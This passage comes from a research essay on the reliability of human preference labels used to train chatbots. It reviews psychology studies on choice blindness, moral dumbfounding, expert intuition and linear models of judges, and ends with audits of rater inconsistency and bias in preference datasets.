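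The experiment proves less than it may seem to, because someone who said the right-hand pair of stockings felt softer may have truthfully reported how it felt and been wrong only about why. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, a review ten years later questioned what Nisbett and Wilson meant by a mental "process" and argued that introspection is hard to test clearly. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. Still, the experiment illustrates a problem for preference data. If raters favor whichever answer appears on the right, the reasons they give are unlikely to reveal it, but showing them the same answers in reverse order will.

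Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observe in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that the 1977 paper was perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness research, yet no experimental program had continued its work. They had developed one themselves. The stocking experiment shows that people's reasons were wrong as a group, but not which individuals were wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) presents a way to identify them.

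An experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 13% of these swaps at once, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned only in the interview afterwards. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect Johansson and colleagues call *choice blindness*. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Independent judges found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

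Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, repeated the trick with 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket, using jars with a compartment at each end. The shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked one, and then sampled the other without being told. Even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half the swaps. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, an experiment with 60 people, detection depended on the expressions in the photographs. Wu applied the method to preference data, testing 50 online workers on pairs of chatbot answers.

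| Study | What people compared | Swaps they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% at once, at most 26% in all |
| Hall and colleagues | Jams | 14% at once, 33% in all |
| Hall and colleagues | Teas | 14% at once, 32% in all |
| *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | Neutral faces | 34% in all |
| *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | Sad faces | 18% in all |
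| Wu | Chatbot answers | 9% in the written justification |

Each of Wu's workers judged 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as the worker's choice and asked for a justification. The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. Of the justifications given for the other 182, 69 fitted the answer the worker had originally chosen, 42 fitted the substituted answer, and 71 were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it".

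A filter for adequate reasons would probably reject the 71 vague justifications. Of the 111 it might keep, 42 (38%) praised an answer the worker had turned down. But the other 69 matched the worker's real choice even though that answer was no longer on the screen, so workers still had some sense of why they had chosen it.

Wu's setting was hard for raters. The justification page showed only one answer, whereas professional annotation tools often show both. The workers also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance. Many of them may therefore have had no firm preference to remember, and Wu's low detection rate may partly measure these non-attitudes.

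Some people may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants were afraid to point out something odd. But in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils for signs that they had detected a swap without reporting it, and Wu interprets this work as evidence that some do. Whether or not they notice the swap, people who don't report it still give a reason for a choice they didn't make.

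Ordinary annotation pages don't swap the answers, so none of these experiments can measure how often raters misreport the reasons for their real choices. The evidence from Johansson and colleagues supports the conclusion that people can readily write a fluent, confident reason for a choice they never made, so a developer can't treat fluency and confidence as signs that a reason is true. It doesn't establish the "radical" reading they mention, in which invented reasons are the norm and truthful ones the exception.

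### People who seem to have no reason

In *moral dumbfounding*, people hold firmly to a moral judgment but seem to have no reason for it, whereas in choice blindness they readily give reasons for a choice they didn't make. The idea comes from an unpublished 2000 study by Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, a critique by Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), reports the study's method and figures. Haidt and his colleagues interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. One story they used was about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

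Whenever a student objected, the interviewer replied that nobody had come to harm. The share of students who found the act acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Many of the others eventually said they just knew the act was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgments come from rapid feelings, and that people mostly find reasons afterwards.

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students did have reasons, but that the interview stopped the students from using them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable it was that the siblings' relationship wouldn't suffer, and the average rating was 25 out of 100. They then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved of the act. The interviewer told 19 of these that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons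 they cited from a prepared list fell from two to almost zero.

Fifteen of the 21 students endorsed the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 doubted that the siblings would escape bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said that they felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

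In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to disapprove of the act. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the act did no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Four of the 14 had disapproved anyway, and after further interviews only one still held that judgment without a reason. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of moral dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

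That figure understates how often dumbfounding occurs among the students who could show it. The other 39 had possible reasons and so couldn't qualify, which makes 1 in 14 a fairer rate. Even so, 10 of those 14 had found the act acceptable, as one would expect if people's judgments usually fit their reasons.

McHugh and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or rationalizations*, raise the deeper objection that people can agree with a reason even if their judgment doesn't rest on it. As stronger evidence that it does, they would require people to state the reason themselves and apply it consistently across situations. Developers could hold raters to the same standard. If a rater rejects an answer as "too long", the developer can check whether they also mark down other long answers that are no more useful than short ones.

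The interviews also suggest how an annotation form could lead raters with good reasons to leave their labels unexplained. Suppose the instructions tell raters to ignore style, but a rater prefers an answer because its style makes a difficult point clear. The rater may leave the box for reasons empty, or write "just better", because the real reason seems to break the rules. Explained-only training would discard that label, although the rater might have given the reason if asked a different question.

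### The case for trusting what people report

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report the thoughts passing through their attention if they speak them aloud at the time. Explaining those thoughts is a different task, because people have to look for causes and connections they may not have noticed. A rater thinking aloud might say, "That date looks wrong. No, it's right. This second paragraph drags," but might write only "more concise" when asked to justify the choice afterwards.

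Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this distinction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011). They combined 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants, comparing people who verbalized their thoughts with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), though it tended to slow people down. Asking people to describe or explain what they were doing improved their performance.

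Many of the tasks in studies that find this improvement are puzzles with a correct answer, which may be why their results differ from the jam experiment's. Explaining a step in a puzzle makes people check whether it is right, which they can't do when they explain why one jam tastes better. Wilson and colleagues accept a similar limit on their findings. They expect little harm when people explain their opinion of a can opener, because the few plausible reasons for liking one are probably the real ones. They also report that people who focus on their feelings without trying to explain them don't change their attitudes in the same way.

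Later research has cast doubt on a stronger claim against deliberation, that unconscious thought handles complex choices better than conscious thought. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues proposed this in 2006, when they reported that people choosing among cars with many listed attributes chose better after a few minutes of distraction than after a few minutes of conscious thought. If they were right, developers might get better judgments of long, complicated answers by distracting raters first. But in *On Making the Right Choice* (2015), Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no advantage from distraction in an experiment with 399 people. They also analyzed the earlier studies and found that the positive results came mainly from small samples.

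The jam and poster experiments don't depend on unconscious thought. Their control groups could think about the options as much as they liked, but weren't asked to give reasons. So the failure of the unconscious-thought claim removes an argument for judging without deliberation, but leaves open whether asking people for reasons can distort their preferences.

### From posters to chatbot answers

In the poster experiment, people wrote their reasons before they rated or chose anything. A developer can avoid that order by recording a rater's choice before asking for the reason, as Wu did. This protects the first few labels, but raters who judge hundreds of pairs soon learn to expect the question. They may then choose whatever is easiest to defend, as in Nguyen's account of experts who have to justify themselves to outsiders. These experiments can't show whether that happens, because each person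 made only a few judgments. The closest evidence is a study that Wilson and colleagues mention, in which people analyzed their reasons four separate times. Their attitudes changed about as much as those of people who did so once, so repetition neither strengthened nor weakened the effect.

Collecting more labels won't help if giving reasons pushes every rater in the same direction. That seems to have happened in the poster study, since the women who gave reasons moved as a group toward the humorous posters. Raters who must explain their choices might likewise all move toward answers with easily named merits, such as headings and numbered steps.

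The size of the effect probably depends on the prompt. A question about the boiling point of water resembles the can opener, because the plausible reason for preferring one answer is also the real one. Two lines of verse about snow are more like the Monet. Asking for reasons should therefore do little harm to labels on factual answers and more to labels on creative writing, but researchers would need to test this on text. They could randomly assign raters to give reasons before choosing, after choosing or not at all, then have them judge the same pairs again a month later without giving reasons. Labels from raters who gave reasons before choosing should match their later judgments less often on the verse than on the factual answers.

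Even a result like that wouldn't prove that the original preferences were sound. The women who took a Monet without giving reasons may have been good judges of painting, or may have picked the poster that students were supposed to like. Their later satisfaction shows that the preference lasted, but a bias can last too. Telling good judgment from bias takes an independent check, which is easier to find in fields with recognized experts.

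Wilson and colleagues found tentative evidence that giving reasons has less effect on people who know more about the subject. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the art posters at 5.6 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those who didn't. Among women who had taken more courses, the figures were 6.5 and 6.3. The sample was too small to establish this difference between the groups, and taking a few art courses doesn't make someone an expert. But an earlier study of political attitudes by Wilson and two others found the same pattern. Less knowledgeable people tended to think of reasons that conflicted with their existing opinion, and then changed the opinion to match. People who knew more about politics thought of reasons that agreed with one another, and didn't change their opinions.

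## Studies of experts: when a judgment without reasons deserves trust

Researchers can test whether an expert's judgment is sound, even when the expert can't explain it, by comparing it with what happens later. For example, they can check a doctor's diagnosis against what later happens to the patient, but they have no similar way to check whether a student chose the right poster.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out to map their disagreements about intuition and found that they mostly agreed. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions worked. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust when it meets two conditions:

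- **A regular environment.** The situation has to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next.
- **A chance to learn.** The expert needs long practice with those cues, and feedback that is quick and clear.

Neither condition requires the expert to name the cues. A child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to say how.

Klein's fireground commanders, who lead firefighting crews, meet both conditions. A burning building probably shows signs that it is about to collapse, and a commander with more than ten years' experience has seen many fires and how they turned out. The commanders usually thought of only one option before acting, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. The commanders imagined carrying out that option, changed it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't fix it.

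Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because history is too complex to forecast that far ahead and practice can't teach people cues that don't exist.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. One early 20th-century physician often had a feeling that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling the patient's tongue. Because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them, which made his predictions come true.

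Confidence does not make a judgment trustworthy when either condition is missing. As an army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Developers who keep only the labels that raters feel confident about may therefore gain little.

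### Do chatbot raters meet the conditions?

Only some prompts produce answers with valid cues to their quality. Working code differs from broken code in ways that a programmer can learn to notice. Tone is fairly regular too, since many readers will find the same sentence cold. But if two answers recommend different careers, the text may contain no sign of which advice will turn out better in twenty years.

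Raters are less likely to meet the second condition. A commander sees whether the roof falls in, but the comparison task doesn't show a rater whether the code ran or the patient followed the advice. A developer can add feedback by telling raters how often they agree with their colleagues. But if those colleagues prefer padded answers, raters will learn to prefer them too, much as the physician learned from his rounds to trust his sense for typhoid.

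Even accurate feedback may not teach people much if it only tells them the right answer. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers in which people predicted something from a set of cues. It found no evidence that learning the outcome of each judgment improved performance, but information about how the cues actually related to the outcome did help. The experiments averaged only about 100 practice trials, so they can't rule out slow learning over a decade of fighting fires. But they suggest that a contractor won't become an expert by seeing "correct" answers for a few weeks.

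Raters can also bring skills they learned elsewhere. Kahneman and Klein note that anyone can hear tension or fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone. A contractor with no special training has spent a lifetime talking with people and quickly seeing their reactions, and may judge tone well without being able to explain how. The same contractor may know nothing about tax law. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud.

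A developer deciding whether to trust an unexplained label should consider the prompt's subject and where the rater could have learned to judge responses on it. For example, an editor's unexplained choice between two lines of verse may deserve more trust than the same editor's well-argued choice between two medical diagnoses.

### Formulas against experts

The longest-running argument against unaided expert judgment concerns the difference between clinical and mechanical prediction, as Grove and Meehl (1996) call them in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the case over informally, sometimes discussing it with others. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the information into a prediction.

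In 1954, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and those of simple statistical formulas. The predictions covered outcomes such as academic success and relapse among patients. The formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

Later evidence supports Meehl, but the formulas' advantage is modest. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average across 136 studies. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas did better in 63 of those studies, the clinicians in 8, and neither in 65.

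Kahneman and Klein don't think this shows that experts are incompetent. The studies mostly involved weak cues and noisy outcomes, where a formula has an advantage because it uses every cue the same way each time. They know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians overlooked a strong, simple cue that the formula used.

A formula like Meehl's isn't available for many preference labels, because its weights have to be fitted to known outcomes. A developer can check afterwards whether code ran, but nothing that happens later will show which line about snow was better.

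### A model that beats the expert it copies

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested replacing an expert with a model of that expert's own judgments. The method is for cases where nobody has recorded the outcomes. Psychologists call it *judgmental bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics.

Goldberg reanalyzed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. They had rated 861 patients from the 11 scores that each received on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The method works like this:

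1. A psychologist rates a set of patients.
2. A regression finds the 11 weights that best reproduce those ratings from the scores. It doesn't use the patients' true diagnoses.
3. The weighted sum of the scores then rates patients in the psychologist's place.

Goldberg used the true diagnoses only at the end, to test both sets of ratings. The models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied in 25 of 29 cases (86%). The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists' ratings and 0.31 for the models'. When Goldberg fitted each model to only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

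A model of an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert because people are inconsistent. Suppose a model fitted to an editor's ratings counts accuracy twice as much as clarity. An answer that scores 4 for accuracy and 3 for clarity then gets 11 points from the model every time, while the editor might give it 12 in the morning and 9 when tired.

But a weighted sum can also miss something. The editor may recognize that a blunt sentence works well after a long one, though neither is good alone. An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work separates the two effects:

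accuracy of the expert = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

accuracy of the model = G·R_e

All the terms are correlations. R_e measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome, and R_s measures how well a weighted sum predicts the expert's judgments. G measures how closely these two weighted sums agree. C measures how closely the part of the expert's judgments that the expert's weighted sum misses matches the part of the outcome that the best one misses, so skill at reading combinations of cues would show up in C.

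For the average psychologist in Goldberg's study, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first part of the expert's accuracy comes to 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with the model raises the first part to 0.31, because the model applies the weights with perfect consistency, but removes the second part. The psychologists therefore had some skill that the weighted sum couldn't copy, amounting to about a sixth of their accuracy, but they lost more through inconsistency than they gained from that skill.

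The result changed when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a model of the average. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model could remove little more, and it lost the information in the ratings that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

Other studies usually find that the model does better, though by varying amounts. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's 259 sets of conditions, the average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of them. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) examined 52 tasks chosen to resemble real decisions and found an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, though the study found no clear evidence that expertise explained the difference. The gain was also 0.03 on the four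 tasks where accuracy was measured against somebody's judgment, as it would be for most writing, but four tasks are too few to show whether that gain was real.

### What bootstrapping implies for unexplained labels

Goldberg's models learned only from ratings given without reasons. Training only on explained judgments would have thrown all of those ratings away, although they contained enough information to build models more accurate than the raters. A reward model also applies what it has learned consistently, so it could match a rater's considered judgments better than the rater's own hurried ones do.

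Bootstrapping is also evidence against intuition, because the model improves on the expert by leaving out whatever made the expert treat similar cases differently. A psychologist may have felt that one patient was an exception, but on average such feelings made the judgments less accurate. The model also reproduces the expert's consistent errors. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will give it the wrong weight too.

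The expert's weights may not even be worth copying. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reports that he and Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 models for each task, choosing the weights at random but making sure that each cue counted in the right direction. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

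| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychotic from neurotic patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting professors' ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Estimating the value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

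The random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights did better on every task. This held even for the ellipses, whose value the experimenters had set with a formula that multiplied features. So Dawes doubts that the model captures hidden knowledge of how much each cue matters. Its accuracy came from the judges' knowledge of which direction each cue pointed in and from adding the cues consistently.

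Dawes reports one published exception, in which experts predicted better than models of their own judgments. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models 72%. But when Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios and refitted the models, most of the models beat their loan officers. Whether the expert or the model predicts better can therefore depend on how the cues are expressed as numbers.

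The psychologists and the loan officers worked from a short list of numbers. A rater comparing two poems has no such list and must choose what to look at, which Dawes thinks people are good at. His example is a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long patients survived, but a regression on the recorded features predicted it.

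If raters resemble those doctors, a developer could ask them to score separate qualities and have a model combine the scores. But someone has to name the qualities first, so the model would miss any quality, such as rhythm, that nobody thought to list.

### How well experts know what they rely on

Researchers can also use bootstrapping to test how well experts understand their own judgments. They ask the experts how much weight they give each cue, then compare the answers with the weights that best reproduce the experts' judgments. In a 1971 review of this work, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people tend to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. A rater might therefore list five reasons for preferring an answer even though length and accuracy account for nearly all of their choices.

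The fitted weights don't directly record how an expert thinks, however. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, used the word "paramorphic" for a model that reproduces someone's judgments but isn't meant to describe the mental process behind them. Very different weights can also produce similar scores. Suppose an expert claims to count clarity twice as much as accuracy, but the fitted weights are twice as large for accuracy. If the two qualities are uncorrelated, the scores from the claimed and fitted weights still have a correlation of 0.80. If good answers tend to have both qualities, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93. The expert's account would then predict the choices fairly well even though it gets the weights wrong.

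People may also recognize more than they can state. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty showed people several sets of fitted weights, including one derived from their own judgments, and found that many could identify it. A developer could similarly show raters a chart of their past choices. A rater who never mentioned length might agree that it had mattered, or be dismayed that it had. That reaction would help the developer tell whether the rater endorses the preference or considers it a bias.

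### What an expert can say and what can be said

Commercial egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching to avoid paying for their feed. The two sexes look almost identical at that age, so producers employ specialists who turn back the opening under the tail and look for a bump about the size of a pinhead. Philosophers and psychologists often cite these chick sexers as people who can't explain their skill. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers say they often have no idea how they decide and just see that the chick is male or female.

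Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each of 18 photographs. They compared the circled areas and noticed that the bump bulged outward in males and was flat or hollow in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed it was the right one.

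They then gave the 18 photographs to 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chicks. Half of them spent about a minute reading a page of instructions on where to look. The page described the male's bump as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and the female's as flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Five professional sexers took the same test.

| Group | Photographs identified correctly |
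|---|---|
| Novices before the instructions | 60.5% |
| The same novices after the instructions | 84% |
| Novices without instructions, first attempt | 59% |
| Novices without instructions, second attempt | 54% |
| Professional sexers | 72% |

The instructed novices also came to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the photographs rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards. This suggests that the page of instructions captured much of what the professionals relied on, rather than a different method that also worked.

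A minute's reading didn't make anyone a professional chick sexer. Professionals sort 1,000 live chicks an hour with about 98% accuracy. They can squeeze the bump to see its shape better, which takes manual skill and isn't possible with a photograph. The photographs also came from a catalog of rare and difficult types. Professionals reach 95% accuracy in two or three months but need several years to learn the rarest types, where the simple rule may fail. Biederman and Shiffrar think professionals recognize those types by their resemblance to particular chicks they have seen before.

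Some of the sexers could partly describe the cue, calling the males "round" and the females "pointy". But none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked the results. Although the rule could be stated in a sentence or two, the trade continued to teach the skill mostly by example.

An expert's own account of a judgment is therefore a poor measure of how much of it can be put into words. Klein's colleagues found the same with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who could often detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't describe how they knew. When interviewers took them back through particular cases, they described a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After nurses at a second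 hospital confirmed the findings, the researchers turned them into a training program.

Explained-only training would discard the nurses' judgments, because it keeps only those that raters can explain in writing at the time. Giving a language model only an expert's stated criteria similarly leaves out the cues that the expert hasn't noticed using. Researchers in the chick and nurse studies instead treated unexplained judgments as evidence and searched them for a rule. Someone studying preference labels could interview editors about particular pairs of answers, propose a rule, and test whether newcomers who read it make the same choices as the editors.

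These successes depended on an independent check. Hatcheries can cut open a doubtful chick, and a blood test eventually shows whether the baby was infected. A rule extracted from editors' choices might let newcomers imitate the editors perfectly without showing that the editors had good taste. Kahneman and Klein expect searches for the cues behind experts' judgments to succeed mainly where valid cues exist. Interviewing stock traders about their hunches would probably yield many cues, but no reliable way to predict share prices.

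### Choosing the better of two essays

Schools use a version of the rater's task called *comparative judgment*. Examiners read two essays and choose the better one, without awarding marks or consulting a rubric. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who worked out in 1927 how to turn paired choices into a scale. Examiners' choices now usually go into the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar one, so essays are scored in much the same way as chatbot answers.

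Supporters of the method point to its high reliability. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects differences the judges see between essays rather than error. In 2019, San Verhavert and colleagues analyzed 49 of these assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per essay, and 0.90 took 26 to 37.

Comparing those figures with the reliability of a single examiner marking with a rubric is unfair, because at 30 comparisons per essay, examiners read each essay 30 times. If one examiner's rubric marks had a reliability of only 0.5, the average of nine independent examiners' marks would also have a reliability of 0.90. Pooling accounts for much of the high reliability with either method. Comparing two essays is often quicker than marking one in detail, so a fair test would give both methods the same amount of examiners'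 time.

To save effort, some systems use *adaptive pairing*, in which software matches essays whose scores so far are close. Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, found that this inflates the reported reliability, which in simulations can be high even when the judges choose at random.

Suppose an average essay wins its first few comparisons by luck. The software then matches it with other early winners, so it is seldom compared with the weaker essays that might have exposed the mistake. Unlucky essays are likewise matched with one another. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts the spread as real differences in quality. Developers who choose pairs of chatbot answers adaptively could overestimate the reliability of their scores in the same way. To guard against this, they can pair some answers at random, or have two separate groups of raters each build a scale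 and check whether the scales agree.

Agreement between two groups would show that their judgments share a basis, but not what that basis is. When Marije Lesterhuis and colleagues asked teachers to explain their choices between students' argumentative essays, the teachers cited several aspects of quality, including the argument and the organization. That is reassuring, but people's accounts of their own reasons can omit an influence such as neat handwriting. A more direct test is to copy out the same essay in neat and untidy handwriting and compare the scores.

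## Audits of preference data: inconsistency and bias in unexplained labels

Researchers can check preference labels without asking raters to explain them. Showing a rater the same comparison twice can reveal that they have no settled view, and padding one of the answers can reveal a bias toward longer answers. Both tests therefore work on the unexplained labels that would be discarded if models were trained only on explained ones.

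### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictory scores in two public datasets. In PRISM, 1,396 people talked with language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of very similar items, and counted a conflict when one person's scores for a pair differed by at least 15 points. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

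Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. In 70 of the 136 PRISM conflicts, the prompts matched but the answers didn't, so the rater may have liked one answer more. In four of the seven prompt pairs behind the PluriHarms figure, one prompt was plainly worse (for example, a more graphic request about cruelty to a cat). In about 106 of the 240 PluriHarms conflicts, the rater gave the worse prompt the higher score, as a careful rater should.

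Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. That figure appears to come from a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. PRISM showed people answers from up to four models for each opening prompt, and these alone form roughly 40,000 pairs of different answers. Much of the apparent inconsistency may therefore be people preferring one answer to another.

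A stricter comparison is more convincing. In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, the same person had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand:

| Class | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
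| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

The rater could find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced on one day and evasive on another, so they probably based their verdict on whichever thought came first. A measurement artifact is a mistake in the rating itself. For example, the rater who gave 47 to an answer that merely repeated the question had probably not read it.

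All 44 cases were conflicts, so the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude partly because they couldn't articulate any preference a person might have about such content, which is close to the assumption behind explained-only training. They classed all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The swing from 10 to 100 is good evidence that the "Hello" rater had no stable preference. But whether a case was classed as no preference or a shifting one depends on how well the researchers could imagine reasons.

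Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether wording changed the scores. One rater gave 100, the maximum for harm, to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs asked for essentially the same thing in different words like this:

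| Request | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a bank's executives studied | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| How to find security flaws in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to defeat a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on the last two requests, but the effects on training would differ. For the app request, their inconsistencies almost canceled out, so they would have little effect on a reward model trained on many such scores. For the reactor request, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average, and recruiting more raters wouldn't remove that difference. Raters may share a reaction to alarming words, or the first wording may really describe a somewhat worse request. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that judging two requests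 equivalent takes interpretation.

### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent raters affect collective verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of the same rater's scores. Raters with below-median variation gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others, so the inconsistent raters leaned toward permissive verdicts rather than varying around the same average. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, removing the more variable raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

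This result is weaker than it looks, because the measure of steadiness doesn't use repeated items. PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts. A discerning rater who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a severe one 90 will show a lot of variation, while someone who gives everything about 90 will show little and also have a high average. This may partly explain the link between steadiness and severe ratings. The paper's appendix reports that 17 verdicts flipped when only the steadier raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the more variable ones did. Some of these flips may come from using small panels.

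Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one. They found that inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no distinct group of bad raters to remove. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent a person was.

### Consistency as a rival filter

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks, each of which varies something that shouldn't affect a real preference:

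- **Time.** The rater judges the same item again in a later session. Someone with no view will often give a different verdict.
- **Wording.** The rater judges the same content phrased differently. A changed verdict suggests a preference built on the spot from whatever words stood out.
- **Order.** The rater sees the same two answers with their positions swapped. A preference that stays with the position instead of the answer suggests carelessness.
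- **Related items.** Researchers compare one person's verdicts on different items that involve the same value, such as how frank to be with bad news. An erratic pattern suggests that the person has no settled position, even if each separate verdict is repeatable.

The smallest audit repeats 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines two checks by repeating pairs after a delay with the two answers in reverse order, and reports that raters were highly stable. But its raters judged how similar two answers were, which is a more definite question than which answer is better.

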